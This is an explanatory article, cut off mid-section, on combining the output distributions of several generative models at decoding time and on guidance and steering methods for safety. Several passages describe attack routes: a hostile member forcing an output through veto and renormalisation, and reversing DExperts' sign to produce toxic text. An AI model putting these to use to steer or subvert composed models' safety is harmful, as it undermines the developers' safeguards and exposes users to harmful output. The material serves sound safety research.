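# Decoding-time composition of models: combining output distributions as a safety tool and an attack surface

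## How the predictions of several models are combined

Decoding-time composition means running two or more generative models together, merging their output probabilities into a single distribution, and sampling the text or image from it. This changes only the last step before the output and leaves the models' parameters as they were. Developers use the technique to make a model safer, for instance by using a small model with safety training (training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests) to shift the probabilities of a large model that lacks it. Attackers can use it too, because whoever supplies one of the models or chooses the rule that merges them gains some control over the output. How much control they gain depends mostly on the rule.

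### Logits, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{\ell(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\ell(y)}}$$

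The result is the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token from it at random and appends that token to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens drawn, including the end-of-text token.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and gives them logits of 2.64, 1.61 and 0. The exponentials are 14, 5 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The gap between the logits of A and B, 1.03, is the logarithm of 0.70/0.25. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. A model's logits are therefore its log-probabilities plus a constant that depends on the preceding text but not on the candidate token. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the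 Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) uses this fact to show how adding and subtracting logits affects probabilities.

These methods only work if the models share a vocabulary, and models from different developers usually don't. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by converting each model into a distribution over bytes, the units in which computers store text.

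### Mixture, product and minimum

Suppose a second model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The two models give very different probabilities to A and C, and both give B a moderate probability.

The mixture is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. With equal weights it gives 0.40, 0.275 and 0.325, so A remains the most likely and B is the least likely. Sampling from a mixture is the same as picking one of the models at random, according to the weights, and sampling the token from that model alone.

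The product raises each model's probabilities to a weight, multiplies them, and renormalises the results (rescales them to sum to one). With a weight of one half each, the scores before rescaling are geometric means, here 0.265, 0.274 and 0.173. Dividing by their sum, 0.712, gives about 0.37, 0.38 and 0.24. Averaging the two models' logits and applying softmax gives the same numbers. B now has the highest probability by a narrow margin, although neither model ranks it first.

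The minimum rule scores each token by the lowest probability that any member model assigns it, which here gives 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. These scores sum to 0.40, which is the overlap of the two models, or the probability mass they share. Renormalising the scores gives 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, which makes B by far the most likely token but hides the size of the overlap. Two models with an overlap of 0.004 could produce the same final distribution, and a reader of the output would not know that they had almost nothing in common. The alternative is to abstain, returning no output when the overlap is too small.

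Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, describes a slow procedure that makes the product easier to picture. Each model draws an output independently, and the procedure repeats until all the draws match. The two models above both draw A with probability 0.07, B with 0.075 and C with 0.03, so about one round in six succeeds. The accepted tokens follow the product in which each model has a weight of 1, with probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.17 for C.

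These rules predate language models. Statisticians needed them to combine the judgements of several human experts, and call the mixture a linear opinion pool and the product a logarithmic one. *Conditionally Externally Bayesian Graphs* traces the linear pool to 1961 and the logarithmic pool to work published in 1972 and 1975. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) is a survey with an annotated bibliography, though it is often cited as the source for both. Hinton (1999) brought the product into machine learning under its current name in *Products of Experts*, and credited Genest and Zidek for the background. He added a way to train the experts together so that each could specialise in one constraint. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert might capture tense agreement and another subject-verb agreement. Decoding-time composition mostly combines models that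 are already trained, so only the weights remain to be chosen, as they did when statisticians combined human judgements.

### One family of averages

The three rules turn out to be points on a single scale. Chan and colleagues write the combined distribution as a generalised mean of the members' probabilities $p_k$ with weights $w_k$ and one parameter, $\tau$:

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

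Here $Z$ normalizes the results to sum to one. The formula gives the mixture at $\tau = 1$, the product as $\tau \to 0$, and the minimum as $\tau \to -\infty$. The weights have no effect in the limits $\tau \to \pm\infty$, so a developer can't use them there to favor one member over another.

Each rule is also the best answer to some question of the form "which single distribution lies closest to all the members?", and the rules differ because they measure closeness differently. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

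$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and is not symmetric. The table applies the family to the three-token example, with equal weights, and lists what each rule minimises. For the four middle rows that is the weighted sum over members, and for the two extremes it is the worst case over members.

| Rule | $\tau$ | A | B | C | Divergence minimised |
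|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.125 | Largest log-ratio of combined to member probability |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.324 | 0.505 | 0.171 | Squared gaps divided by the member's probability |
| Product | 0 | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.243 | KL(combination ‖ member) |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.325 | KL(member ‖ combination) |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.416 | 0.230 | 0.354 | Squared gaps divided by the combined probability |
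| Maximum | +∞ | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | Largest log-ratio of member to combined probability |

The probability of the compromise token B falls steadily from 0.625 to 0.188 as $\tau$ rises. Chan and colleagues call the rules with $\tau$ at or below zero consensus-seeking, because the combination gives zero probability to any output that even one member gives zero. They call the rules with $\tau$ above zero coverage-seeking, because an output keeps a nonzero probability if at least one member gives it one.

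The linear and log-linear pools differ because they minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. The log-linear pool minimises KL(combination ‖ member), which is infinite if the combination gives probability to an output that a member rules out, so the pool keeps only outputs that every member allows. The linear pool minimises KL(member ‖ combination), which is infinite if the combination rules out an output that a member allows, so the pool covers every output that any member allows. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* framed the two pools this way, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives short proofs for both.

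Whether the mixture or the minimum works better depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If B is the right answer, the mixture outputs it with probability 0.275, between the members' 0.25 and 0.30, while the minimum outputs it with probability 0.625. If A is the right answer, the minimum outputs it with probability 0.25, compared with the first model's 0.70. A mixture's chance of a correct output is always the weighted average of its members' chances, so it can never exceed that of the best member.

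Chan and colleagues compared the minimum, product, mixture and maximum on five tasks with checkable answers, including database queries, school arithmetic and word sorting. They used either two models or one model under two prompts, and combined the probabilities of complete outputs, which can give quite different results from combining token by token. Consensus-seeking rules did better than averaging the probabilities, and the minimum did best overall. Combinations improved on their best member on every task except a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none specialised in reasoning. The tasks measured only correctness, so the results don't show whether a consensus of models is also less harmful.

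### A guarantee for products

Products come with a mathematical guarantee, which is one reason to take them seriously as a safety tool. Let $T$ be any target distribution, for instance the one an ideal model would have. Let the members be $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, with weights $w_m$ that are non-negative and sum to one, and let the product be

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_m Q_m(x)^{w_m}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \prod_m Q_m(x)^{w_m}$$

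Writing out the divergence from the target to the product gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q^*) = \sum_x T(x)\log T(x) - \sum_m w_m \sum_x T(x)\log Q_m(x) + \log Z$$

Because the weights sum to one, the first term can be split among the members in proportion to their weights. Each share then joins the matching part of the second term to form a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q^*) = \sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q_m) + \log Z$$

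A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so for every output the product's raw score is at most the mixture's probability. The mixture's probabilities sum to 1, so $Z \le 1$ and $\log Z \le 0$. The product is therefore at least as close to the target as its members are on average. Hinton states the result as an inequality with a gap of $\log(1/Z)$, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives the exact identity. The gap is zero when the members are identical and grows as they diverge.

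In the example $Z$ is 0.712, so the gap is 0.34 (in natural logarithms). For a target that always produces B, the two models' divergences are 1.39 and 1.20, which average to about 1.30, and the product's is 0.96, lower than either model's. For a target that always produces A, the models' divergences are 0.36 and 2.30, which average to 1.33. The product's is 0.99, which is lower than the average, as guaranteed, but much higher than the first model's.

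So the guarantee protects more against an unlucky choice of model than against a bad member. If one member gives zero probability to an output that the target can produce, that member's divergence is infinite, and so is the bound. A mixture tolerates a bad member better. It gives every output at least $w_m$ times the probability that member $m$ gives it, so its divergence from the target exceeds member $m$'s by at most $\log(1/w_m)$. With two equally weighted models, the mixture's divergence is at most 0.69 more than the better model's, however bad the other is.

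Both conditions on the weights matter. If the weights don't sum to one, the combination can be overconfident even when every member is perfectly accurate. Hinton's original formula gives every expert a weight of 1, so combining two identical copies of an accurate model squares the right distribution and renormalises it. For the first model above, this turns 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into roughly 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005.

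*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that weights of 1 can still give exactly the correct answer, provided that the product is modified to start from a shared prior and the experts' evidence is independent given the eventual outcome. Two language models trained on much the same web pages hardly meet the independence condition, and multiplying their full probabilities counts the shared evidence twice. Weights that sum to one have a different justification. If every member uses Bayes' rule to update on the same new evidence, the product is exactly what they would get by pooling first and then applying the evidence once. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property.

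### Subtracting a model

Many of the methods that developers use on language models break the other condition, that no weight be negative. They take a base model and add to its logits the difference between the logits of two further models, an expert and an anti-expert, multiplied by a steering strength $\alpha$:

$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{base}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[\ell_{\text{expert}}(x) - \ell_{\text{anti}}(x)\big]$$

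Since logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, this is again a product, one in which the anti-expert has a negative exponent:

$$Q^*(x) \propto Q_{\text{base}}(x)\left[\frac{Q_{\text{expert}}(x)}{Q_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Merchant and Levy use such a steering pair to keep a large model from drawing on knowledge of later events when analysts test its financial forecasts on historical data. The anti-expert is a small model trained on the material to forget, and the expert is a small model trained on the material to keep. When the two assign a token similar probabilities, the ratio is close to 1 and the base model's probability for that token barely changes.

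Suppose the first model from the example is the base, the expert gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the anti-expert gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The ratios of expert to anti-expert probability are then one third, 3 and 1. The combined distribution is about 0.23, 0.73 and 0.05 at a steering strength of 1, and 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02 at a strength of 2. B had a probability of 0.25 in the base model and 0.60 in the expert, so the combination makes B much more likely than any of the individual models does. Developers often want this overshoot. A product with non-negative weights that sum to one can't produce it in the odds between two tokens, because those odds always stay between the lowest and highest that its members give.

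The weights here are 1, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. They still sum to one, so the identity from the previous section survives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q^*) = \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q_{\text{base}}) + \alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q_{\text{expert}}) - \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q_{\text{anti}})\big] + \log Z$$

The bound on $Z$ no longer applies, because the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means holds only for non-negative weights. $Z$ can now exceed 1, and in the example it is 2.38 at a strength of 2. If the right output is A, the divergence from that target is 0.36 for the base model, 1.61 for the expert, 0.51 for the anti-expert and 3.42 for the combination. The combination is further from the target than any of the three models, which could not happen under the original conditions.

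The identity implies that steering helps, in the sense that the combination is closer to the target than the base model is, exactly when $\alpha$ times the expert's advantage over the anti-expert, measured in divergence from the target, is greater than $\log Z$. Checking this directly requires knowing the target, so in practice developers tune $\alpha$ by experiment.

The ratio can distort the result when its denominator is very small. Suppose the base model and the expert each give a token a probability of 0.001, and the anti-expert gives it 0.000001. All three probabilities are low, but the ratio of the expert's to the anti-expert's is 1,000. At a strength of 1, the token's raw score is therefore 1. If the expert and anti-expert agree on all the other tokens, those tokens' scores also total about 1, so the sampler will draw this token roughly half the time. Merchant and Levy report a related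 weakness with models that follow instructions. One small model may favor the same answer format as the large model while the other favors a different one, such as a bullet marker where the large model would write a company's name. The difference in the small models' logits then reflects formatting rather than knowledge, and the output can become unstable.

### How much one member can do

In a mixture, a member with weight $w$ can add at most $w$ to the probability of any output, and the output keeps at least $1-w$ times the probability that the rest of the mixture would give it alone. If the other members give an output zero probability, a hostile member with weight 0.1 can raise it to at most 0.1. If the models are mixed token by token, this limit applies separately to each token, and the chances accumulate over a long text. The same limit applies to a safe member. If an unsafe model produces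 some harmful text with probability 0.8, mixing it in equal parts with a safe model still leaves that text with a probability of at least 0.4.

In a product, any member with positive weight can veto an output by giving it zero probability. This is useful for safety because one cautious model can suppress what all the others would have allowed. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so language models can only approximate a veto, but a very low probability still has a large effect. If the second model in the example lowers A from 0.10 to 0.0001 and moves the difference to C, A falls from 0.37 to about 0.02 in the equal-weight product, but only from 0.40 to 0.35 in the mixture. A confident member therefore has a lot of influence on a product. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-outcome example in which pooling the forecast (0.001, 0.999) with an undecided (0.5, 0.5) produces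 about (0.03, 0.97). A mixture of the two would give roughly (0.25, 0.75).

A group of models influences the combined prediction through its members' weights and confidence, not through their number as such. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that, under both rules, replacing one model with several identical copies that split its weight changes nothing. Giving each copy a full share of its own shifts the result, so anyone who assigns equal weights to every model has to know which ones are the same.

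When renormalisation follows a veto, a member can also use the veto to force a particular output. In a product, a hostile member can push the probability of every other output so low that rescaling gives most of the probability to the one it left alone, even if the other members gave that output very little. The minimum rule has the same weakness. Before rescaling, its score for an output can't exceed the lowest probability any member gives that output, but rescaling divides every score by the overlap. This multiplies the scores by 2.5 in the three-token example, and a member that shares almost nothing with the others can make the factor arbitrarily large.

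## Guidance in image generators

Almost every modern text-to-image system uses classifier-free guidance, which subtracts one prediction from another at each step of generating an image. This makes images sharper and closer to the prompt, but it also pushes them away from the distribution that the method's formula describes. Researchers have calculated exactly how far in simple cases.

### Diffusion models and the score

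A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, developers gradually add Gaussian noise to real images until only noise remains. At each noise level $t$, a neural network learns to estimate the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy images. The score points in the direction that increases probability fastest, so a step along it makes a noisy image more plausible.

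Samplers come in two standard kinds. A deterministic sampler only follows the score, so the starting noise determines the final image. A stochastic sampler follows the score further at each step and adds a little fresh noise. With exact scores and no guidance, the two generate the same distribution of images.

Scores combine in a product just as logits do in language models: the product's score is the weighted sum of its members' scores.

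### Classifier-free guidance and its target

Guidance uses two scores, one for images that fit the prompt $c$ and one for images in general. The second often comes from the same network with an empty prompt. At every noise level the sampler replaces the conditional score with

$$\gamma\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x|c) + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1 it extrapolates away from the unconditional model. The intended result is the tilted distribution,

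$$p_\gamma(x|c) \propto p(x|c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

This is the steering formula for language models with the conditional model as both base and expert, the unconditional model as anti-expert, and a steering strength of $\gamma - 1$. By Bayes' rule it is also proportional to $p(x)\,p(c|x)^{\gamma}$, so it favors images that make the prompt easy to guess. The first version of guidance, from 2021, took $p(c|x)$ from a separate classifier (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*). Ho and Salimans removed the need for the classifier in 2022.

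Suppose that an "image" is a single number. The unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, the conditional one has mean 2 and variance 1, and $\gamma$ is 3. Multiplying Gaussians adds their inverse variances, here with weights 3 and −2. Writing $\mu$ for the means and $v$ for the variances, the target's variance $v$ and mean $m$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{\gamma}{v_c} - \frac{\gamma-1}{v_u} = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5, \qquad \frac{m}{v} = \frac{\gamma\mu_c}{v_c} - \frac{(\gamma-1)\mu_u}{v_u} = 6$$

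The target therefore has a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.4. It overshoots the condition because its mean is further from the unconditional mean than the conditional mean is. Its samples are also less varied, with about 95% lying between 1.2 and 3.6, compared with between 0 and 4 for the conditional samples.

Such a target exists only if the inverse variance is positive, which requires $\gamma/v_c > (\gamma-1)/v_u$. For example, if the conditional variance is 2 and the unconditional variance is 1, this fails for every $\gamma$ of 2 or more. The formula then assigns at least as much density to numbers far from both means as to numbers near them, and no rescaling can make the total equal one.

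The raw scores have a finite total if the unconditional distribution is the average over all prompts and the prompt $c$ has some positive share $\pi$ of them. Then $p(x) \ge \pi\,p(x|c)$ everywhere, so the raw score of $x$ is at most $\pi^{1-\gamma}\,p(x|c)$, which has a finite total. The total can be infinite only when the two models don't meet this condition, for instance because developers trained them separately.

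### Why guided sampling misses the target

The sampler needs the target's score at every noise level. Getting that score would require forming the tilted distribution first and then adding noise. Guidance reverses this order by combining two distributions that already contain noise.

In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to the target gives a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 1.4. Adding the noise before combining the distributions raises the conditional variance to 2 and the unconditional variance to 5, and the combination then has a mean of 2.73 and a variance of 0.91. The gap between the two results widens with more noise. When the noise is very large, the conditional and unconditional variances are almost equal, and the combined mean approaches $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 0 = 6$. The sampler therefore moves toward 6 in its early steps, and the later steps only partly correct this.

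For Gaussians, the sampling equations have exact solutions. The table gives them for this example, starting from very large noise. The last column shows how far the mean moves if the unconditional model's mean falls from 0 to −1.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model alone | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tilted target | 2.40 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Guided, stochastic sampler | 2.63 | 0.27 | +0.31 |
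| Guided, deterministic sampler | 3.00 | 0.06 | +0.50 |

Both samplers overshoot more and lose more variety than the target does. The last column matters if one of the combined models may be faulty or hostile, because with the deterministic sampler, an error in the subtracted model moves the output two and a half times as far as the target's formula implies.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that the two samplers can disagree in this way and that neither necessarily reaches the target. In their example both distributions have mean 0, with variances of 1 and 2. At $\gamma = 10$ the target's variance is 0.18, the stochastic sampler's is 0.11, and the deterministic sampler's is 0.002. They also showed that, with infinitely small steps, each guided step of the stochastic sampler is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the conditional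 distribution followed by a small random move toward a sharper distribution. This sharper distribution combines the two noisy models with strength $2\gamma - 1$, which is 5 when $\gamma = 3$.

The failure is more obvious with two classes that share no images. The label of every image in the chosen class is then certain, so the tilted distribution is the same for all $\gamma \geq 1$, and guidance should change nothing. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that, for one-dimensional classes, the deterministic sampler still concentrates its samples at the edge of the chosen class furthest from the other class. As $\gamma$ grows, the probability of a sample ending anywhere else falls exponentially.

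Their result assumes perfect scores. With imperfect ones, strong guidance can produce outputs that belong to neither class, because the guided path first swings out beyond the edge of the class, where the network has seen few training examples, and then returns. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that for any level of score error, however small, there are cases where a large enough $\gamma$ prevents the path from returning. This fits the distorted pictures users get when they turn guidance up too far. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest choosing the largest strength at which the path doesn't yet swing out and return.

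The mismatch occurs even without subtraction. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a short proof for products with equal positive weights. For several Gaussians with mean 0, adding noise to the product gives the same distribution as multiplying the noised Gaussians only if all the variances are equal.

They also tested whether averaging the scores of similar models improves images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones (lower is better). With five models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaging gave an FID of 4.98. The individual models had a mean FID of 4.79, and the best had 4.65. With four models of human faces, averaging gave 23.4, while the individual models had a mean of 24.2 and the best had 21.7. Picking one model at random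 for each face, which samples from the mixture, gave 20.4. On CIFAR-10, the averaged scores were slightly more accurate by the training objective, so a better score estimate doesn't guarantee better images.

Part of the problem is that samples have many coordinates. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) studied models that begin with a row of blanks and fill in tokens. For a single token, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly. With two tokens it generally doesn't, because the sampler has to choose the first before the second is determined.

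### Mode collapse

Users of image generators notice the loss of variety when the same pose, layout or colors recur whatever the starting noise. In November 2026 Pfrommer and colleagues gave an exact formula for this loss in a model richer than a pair of Gaussians. They represent the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian and the conditional one as several clusters, all at the same distance from the Gaussian's centre. Earlier theory usually made the unconditional distribution the more complicated one. They argue that their version is more realistic because, in practice, unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones.

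In this model guidance has two effects. It multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by $\gamma$, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the cluster. It also multiplies the density of each image $x$ by the factor

$$W(x) = \gamma^{n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\|z(x)\|^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $z(x)$ is the starting noise from which the guided sampler arrives at $x$, measured in units of the clusters' spread. The factor arises because the stretched clusters would need starting noise of variance $\gamma$, while the sampler begins with variance 1. $W$ is the ratio between those two noise distributions. It is largest for the image that grows from zero noise, so outputs concentrate around that image.

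The coefficient $(\gamma-1)/2\gamma$ never exceeds one half, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that $W$ can't become narrower than a Gaussian with the clusters' own spread, however large $\gamma$ gets. So the theory predicts a drift toward one prototype without total collapse.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models of their own. For FLUX, they chose prompts that split almost evenly between two kinds of picture without extra guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from the same 512 starting noises at increasing guidance strengths $\gamma$. The share that matched the zero-noise image rose with $\gamma$, but some of the other kind remained even at high strength. Real models can't handle an input of exactly zero noise, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise. The theory also assumes that the conditional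 clusters and the unconditional distribution have the same spread, which they call unrealistic. The experiments therefore support the direction of the drift and the existence of a limit more than they support the exact formula.

To speed up generation, developers often train a single network to imitate a guided pair, and that network inherits the pair's drift even though it doesn't combine any outputs itself.

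### When composition is exact

Some products do survive the noise. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, found a condition under which combining scores samples exactly the right distribution. They consider a background distribution $p_b$ and several concept distributions $p_1, \dots, p_k$, combined as

$$\hat p(x) \propto p_b(x)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

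The condition requires an image's coordinates to divide into separate blocks, one for each concept and one left over. Each concept's distribution $p_i$ must match the background distribution outside block $i$, and under $p_i$ that block must be independent of the other coordinates. The blocks must also be independent of one another under the background distribution. One could then sample from $p_i$ by drawing a background image and overwriting block $i$.

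The proof has two steps. In the ratio $p_i(x)/p_b(x)$, everything outside block $i$ cancels, which leaves

$$\hat p(x) = p_b(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i(x_{i})$$

where $x_i$ is the content of block $i$. Each block therefore looks exactly as its own concept model would make it. The second step is that diffusion adds noise to each coordinate independently, so blocks that were independent before remain independent. Combining first and adding noise afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order, and an ordinary sampler is correct.

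Bradley and colleagues tested this on computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. Each concept model generates one object at a fixed position in an otherwise empty scene, and the background model generates empty scenes. This setup nearly meets the condition, and the combined models produced scenes with several objects, although no model had been trained on scenes with more than one. Quality fell as more objects were added, because objects cast shadows on each other's regions of the image.

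They then kept the same concept models and changed only the background, to a model of scenes with one object at a random position. This is the usual choice, since it is the unconditional model, but it violates the condition because an object in one place means there is none elsewhere. The combination failed entirely and often produced no objects. A small calculation in the paper shows why. Let concept $i$ set coordinate $i$ to 1 and all others to 0, and combine all $n$ concepts. With an all-zero background, the most likely result has a 1 in every position, as intended. With the average of the concepts as background, the most likely result has $1/n$ in every position.

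Composition can also fail when two concepts control the same coordinates. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gives strange animals because both prompts determine the subject, while "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" combine well. In an experiment with colored squares, red and blue combined correctly, but red and yellow produced a single yellow square, because yellow on a screen is red plus green and so both colors use the red channel.

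Guidance itself fails the condition in the same way. At $\gamma = 3$, the tilted distribution is $p(x)$ multiplied three times by $p(x|c)/p(x)$, so it combines three copies of the same concept, all of which act on the same coordinates.

Bradley and colleagues prove that the product is also the right distribution when the concepts separate into blocks after a smooth, reversible change from pixels to other coordinates, such as ones that isolate style from content. In this case, however, the guarantee covers only the noise-free distribution, which an ordinary diffusion sampler may not reach.

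### Correcting the sampler

One remedy is to use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws from a distribution by taking a long random walk through it. At each noise level, the sampler runs such a walk on the product of the noisy models, then lowers the noise and repeats. The intermediate products don't have to be stages of a real diffusion process, because they only lead the sampler to the final product. Only the final product has to be correct, and since no noise remains there, it doesn't matter whether noise is added before or after the models are multiplied.

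Each move of the walk follows the score and adds some randomness. Because the moves have a finite size, they introduce errors. Metropolis–Hastings, the standard correction, compares the probability of the proposed image with that of the current one and rejects some moves. But most diffusion models provide only the score, not the probability. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference in log-probability by adding up the score along a path between the two images, much as one can work out a change in altitude from the slope of a trail.

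The first test used the product of two simple distributions in the plane: a ring of eight clusters and a strip covering two of them. The ordinary sampler's output had a Wasserstein distance of 5.8 from the correct distribution (roughly how far the points would have to move to match it), and the best corrected sampler's had 2.7. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correction reduced the FID of a classifier-guided generator from 14.5 to 11.6 (lower is better). A separate classifier recognised the intended object in 50.0% of images before the correction and 49.9% after.

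The correction requires much more computation. In two dimensions, the ordinary sampler took 0.11 seconds, while the corrected ones took between 1.5 and 10.6 seconds, depending on the method. The ImageNet version adds roughly eighteen score evaluations to each of 1,000 denoising steps. In a similar test on small photographs, the sampler rejected about 95% of the proposed moves at the best settings.

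This method doesn't always work either. A network's estimated score may not be the gradient of any probability, so the rejection rule is only approximate, and Sjöberg and colleagues don't claim that the walk is guaranteed to settle on the right distribution. Bradley and colleagues found that a related method, which also adds random moves between denoising steps, still failed on overlapping colors. They prove that a product of distributions can change abruptly as the noise falls, even when each distribution in it changes smoothly. When that happens, samples from one noise level are poor starting points for the next.

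### Guidance as a safety tool

The subtracted model can also represent content the developer wants to exclude. The best-known version is Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski et al., 2023), which adds a third prediction to the usual two, conditioned on a text that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity. Where the prompt's prediction is close to the unwanted one, the sampler moves away from the unwanted content, and elsewhere it leaves the image alone. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images about 39% of the time, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to about 9%.

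Developers tune the guidance strength by experiment, as they do with a steering pair. Guidance lowers the probability of unwanted images but doesn't cap the probability that remains. The tilted formula doesn't describe the output exactly either, because guidance combines noisy predictions.

In 2025 Kim and colleagues proposed a "safe denoiser" that avoids the mismatch in principle. It treats the model's distribution as a mixture of safe and unsafe images, and mixtures, unlike products, commute with noise: adding noise to a mixture is the same as adding noise to each part and then mixing. Let $D(x)$ be the model's best guess of the clean image behind a noisy image $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that $x$ came from an unsafe one. Then $D$ is the average of the safe and unsafe guesses with weights $1-r$ and $r$, and solving for the safe guess gives

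$$D_{\text{safe}}(x) = D(x) + \frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)}\,\big[D(x) - D_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\big]$$

This equation again subtracts an unwanted prediction, but the probabilities now determine the strength of the subtraction. The strength is zero when the noisy image can't have come from an unsafe one, and grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. The equation is exact at every noise level if $r$ and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ are exact. In practice, developers must estimate both from a limited collection of unsafe images, so the protection depends on how well that collection represents what they want to exclude.

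## Proxy-tuning: steering a large model with a small pair

Proxy-tuning gives a large language model roughly the effect of extra training without changing the model itself. A developer trains a small model instead, measures how the training changed its logits, and adds that change to the large model's logits at every token:

$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{large}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[\ell_{\text{small, tuned}}(x) - \ell_{\text{small, untuned}}(x)\big]$$

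Proxy-tuning uses the steering formula from the first section, with the tuned small model as the expert and the same model before tuning as the anti-expert. The developer needs only output probabilities from the large model, so the method can work even when that model's parameters are private.

### DExperts

The formula began as a way to reduce toxic text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, with two other GPT-2 models trained on online comments. The expert was trained on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The team generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier.

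Without steering, 52.0% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 12.8% with the large pair and 11.8% with a pair of the smallest GPT-2 models. It also made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with the large pair and to 38.2 with the small one.

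Most of the effect came from the subtraction. The expert alone still produced toxic text for 46.4% of prompts, with a perplexity of 40.6. Both models had learned to write like online commenters, so the subtraction largely cancelled that style and left the difference in toxicity.

Liu and colleagues also guarded against the distortion that arises when the anti-expert's probability for a token is very small. Before adding the difference, they kept only the base model's most likely tokens, just enough to cover 90% of its probability. The pair could then reorder these plausible tokens but not restore the discarded ones.

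The method cut GPT-3 Ada's toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%, although OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match the best earlier method. Reversing the sign of α steers the model toward toxic text instead, so anyone who wants such text needs just as little access and data.

### The reward inside a tuned model

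It isn't obvious that a change learned by a small model should suit a much larger one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, gave a reason, starting from a standard description of fine-tuning (the training that follows pretraining). Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a score for how good the complete output $y$ is as a response to the prompt $x$. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the original model:

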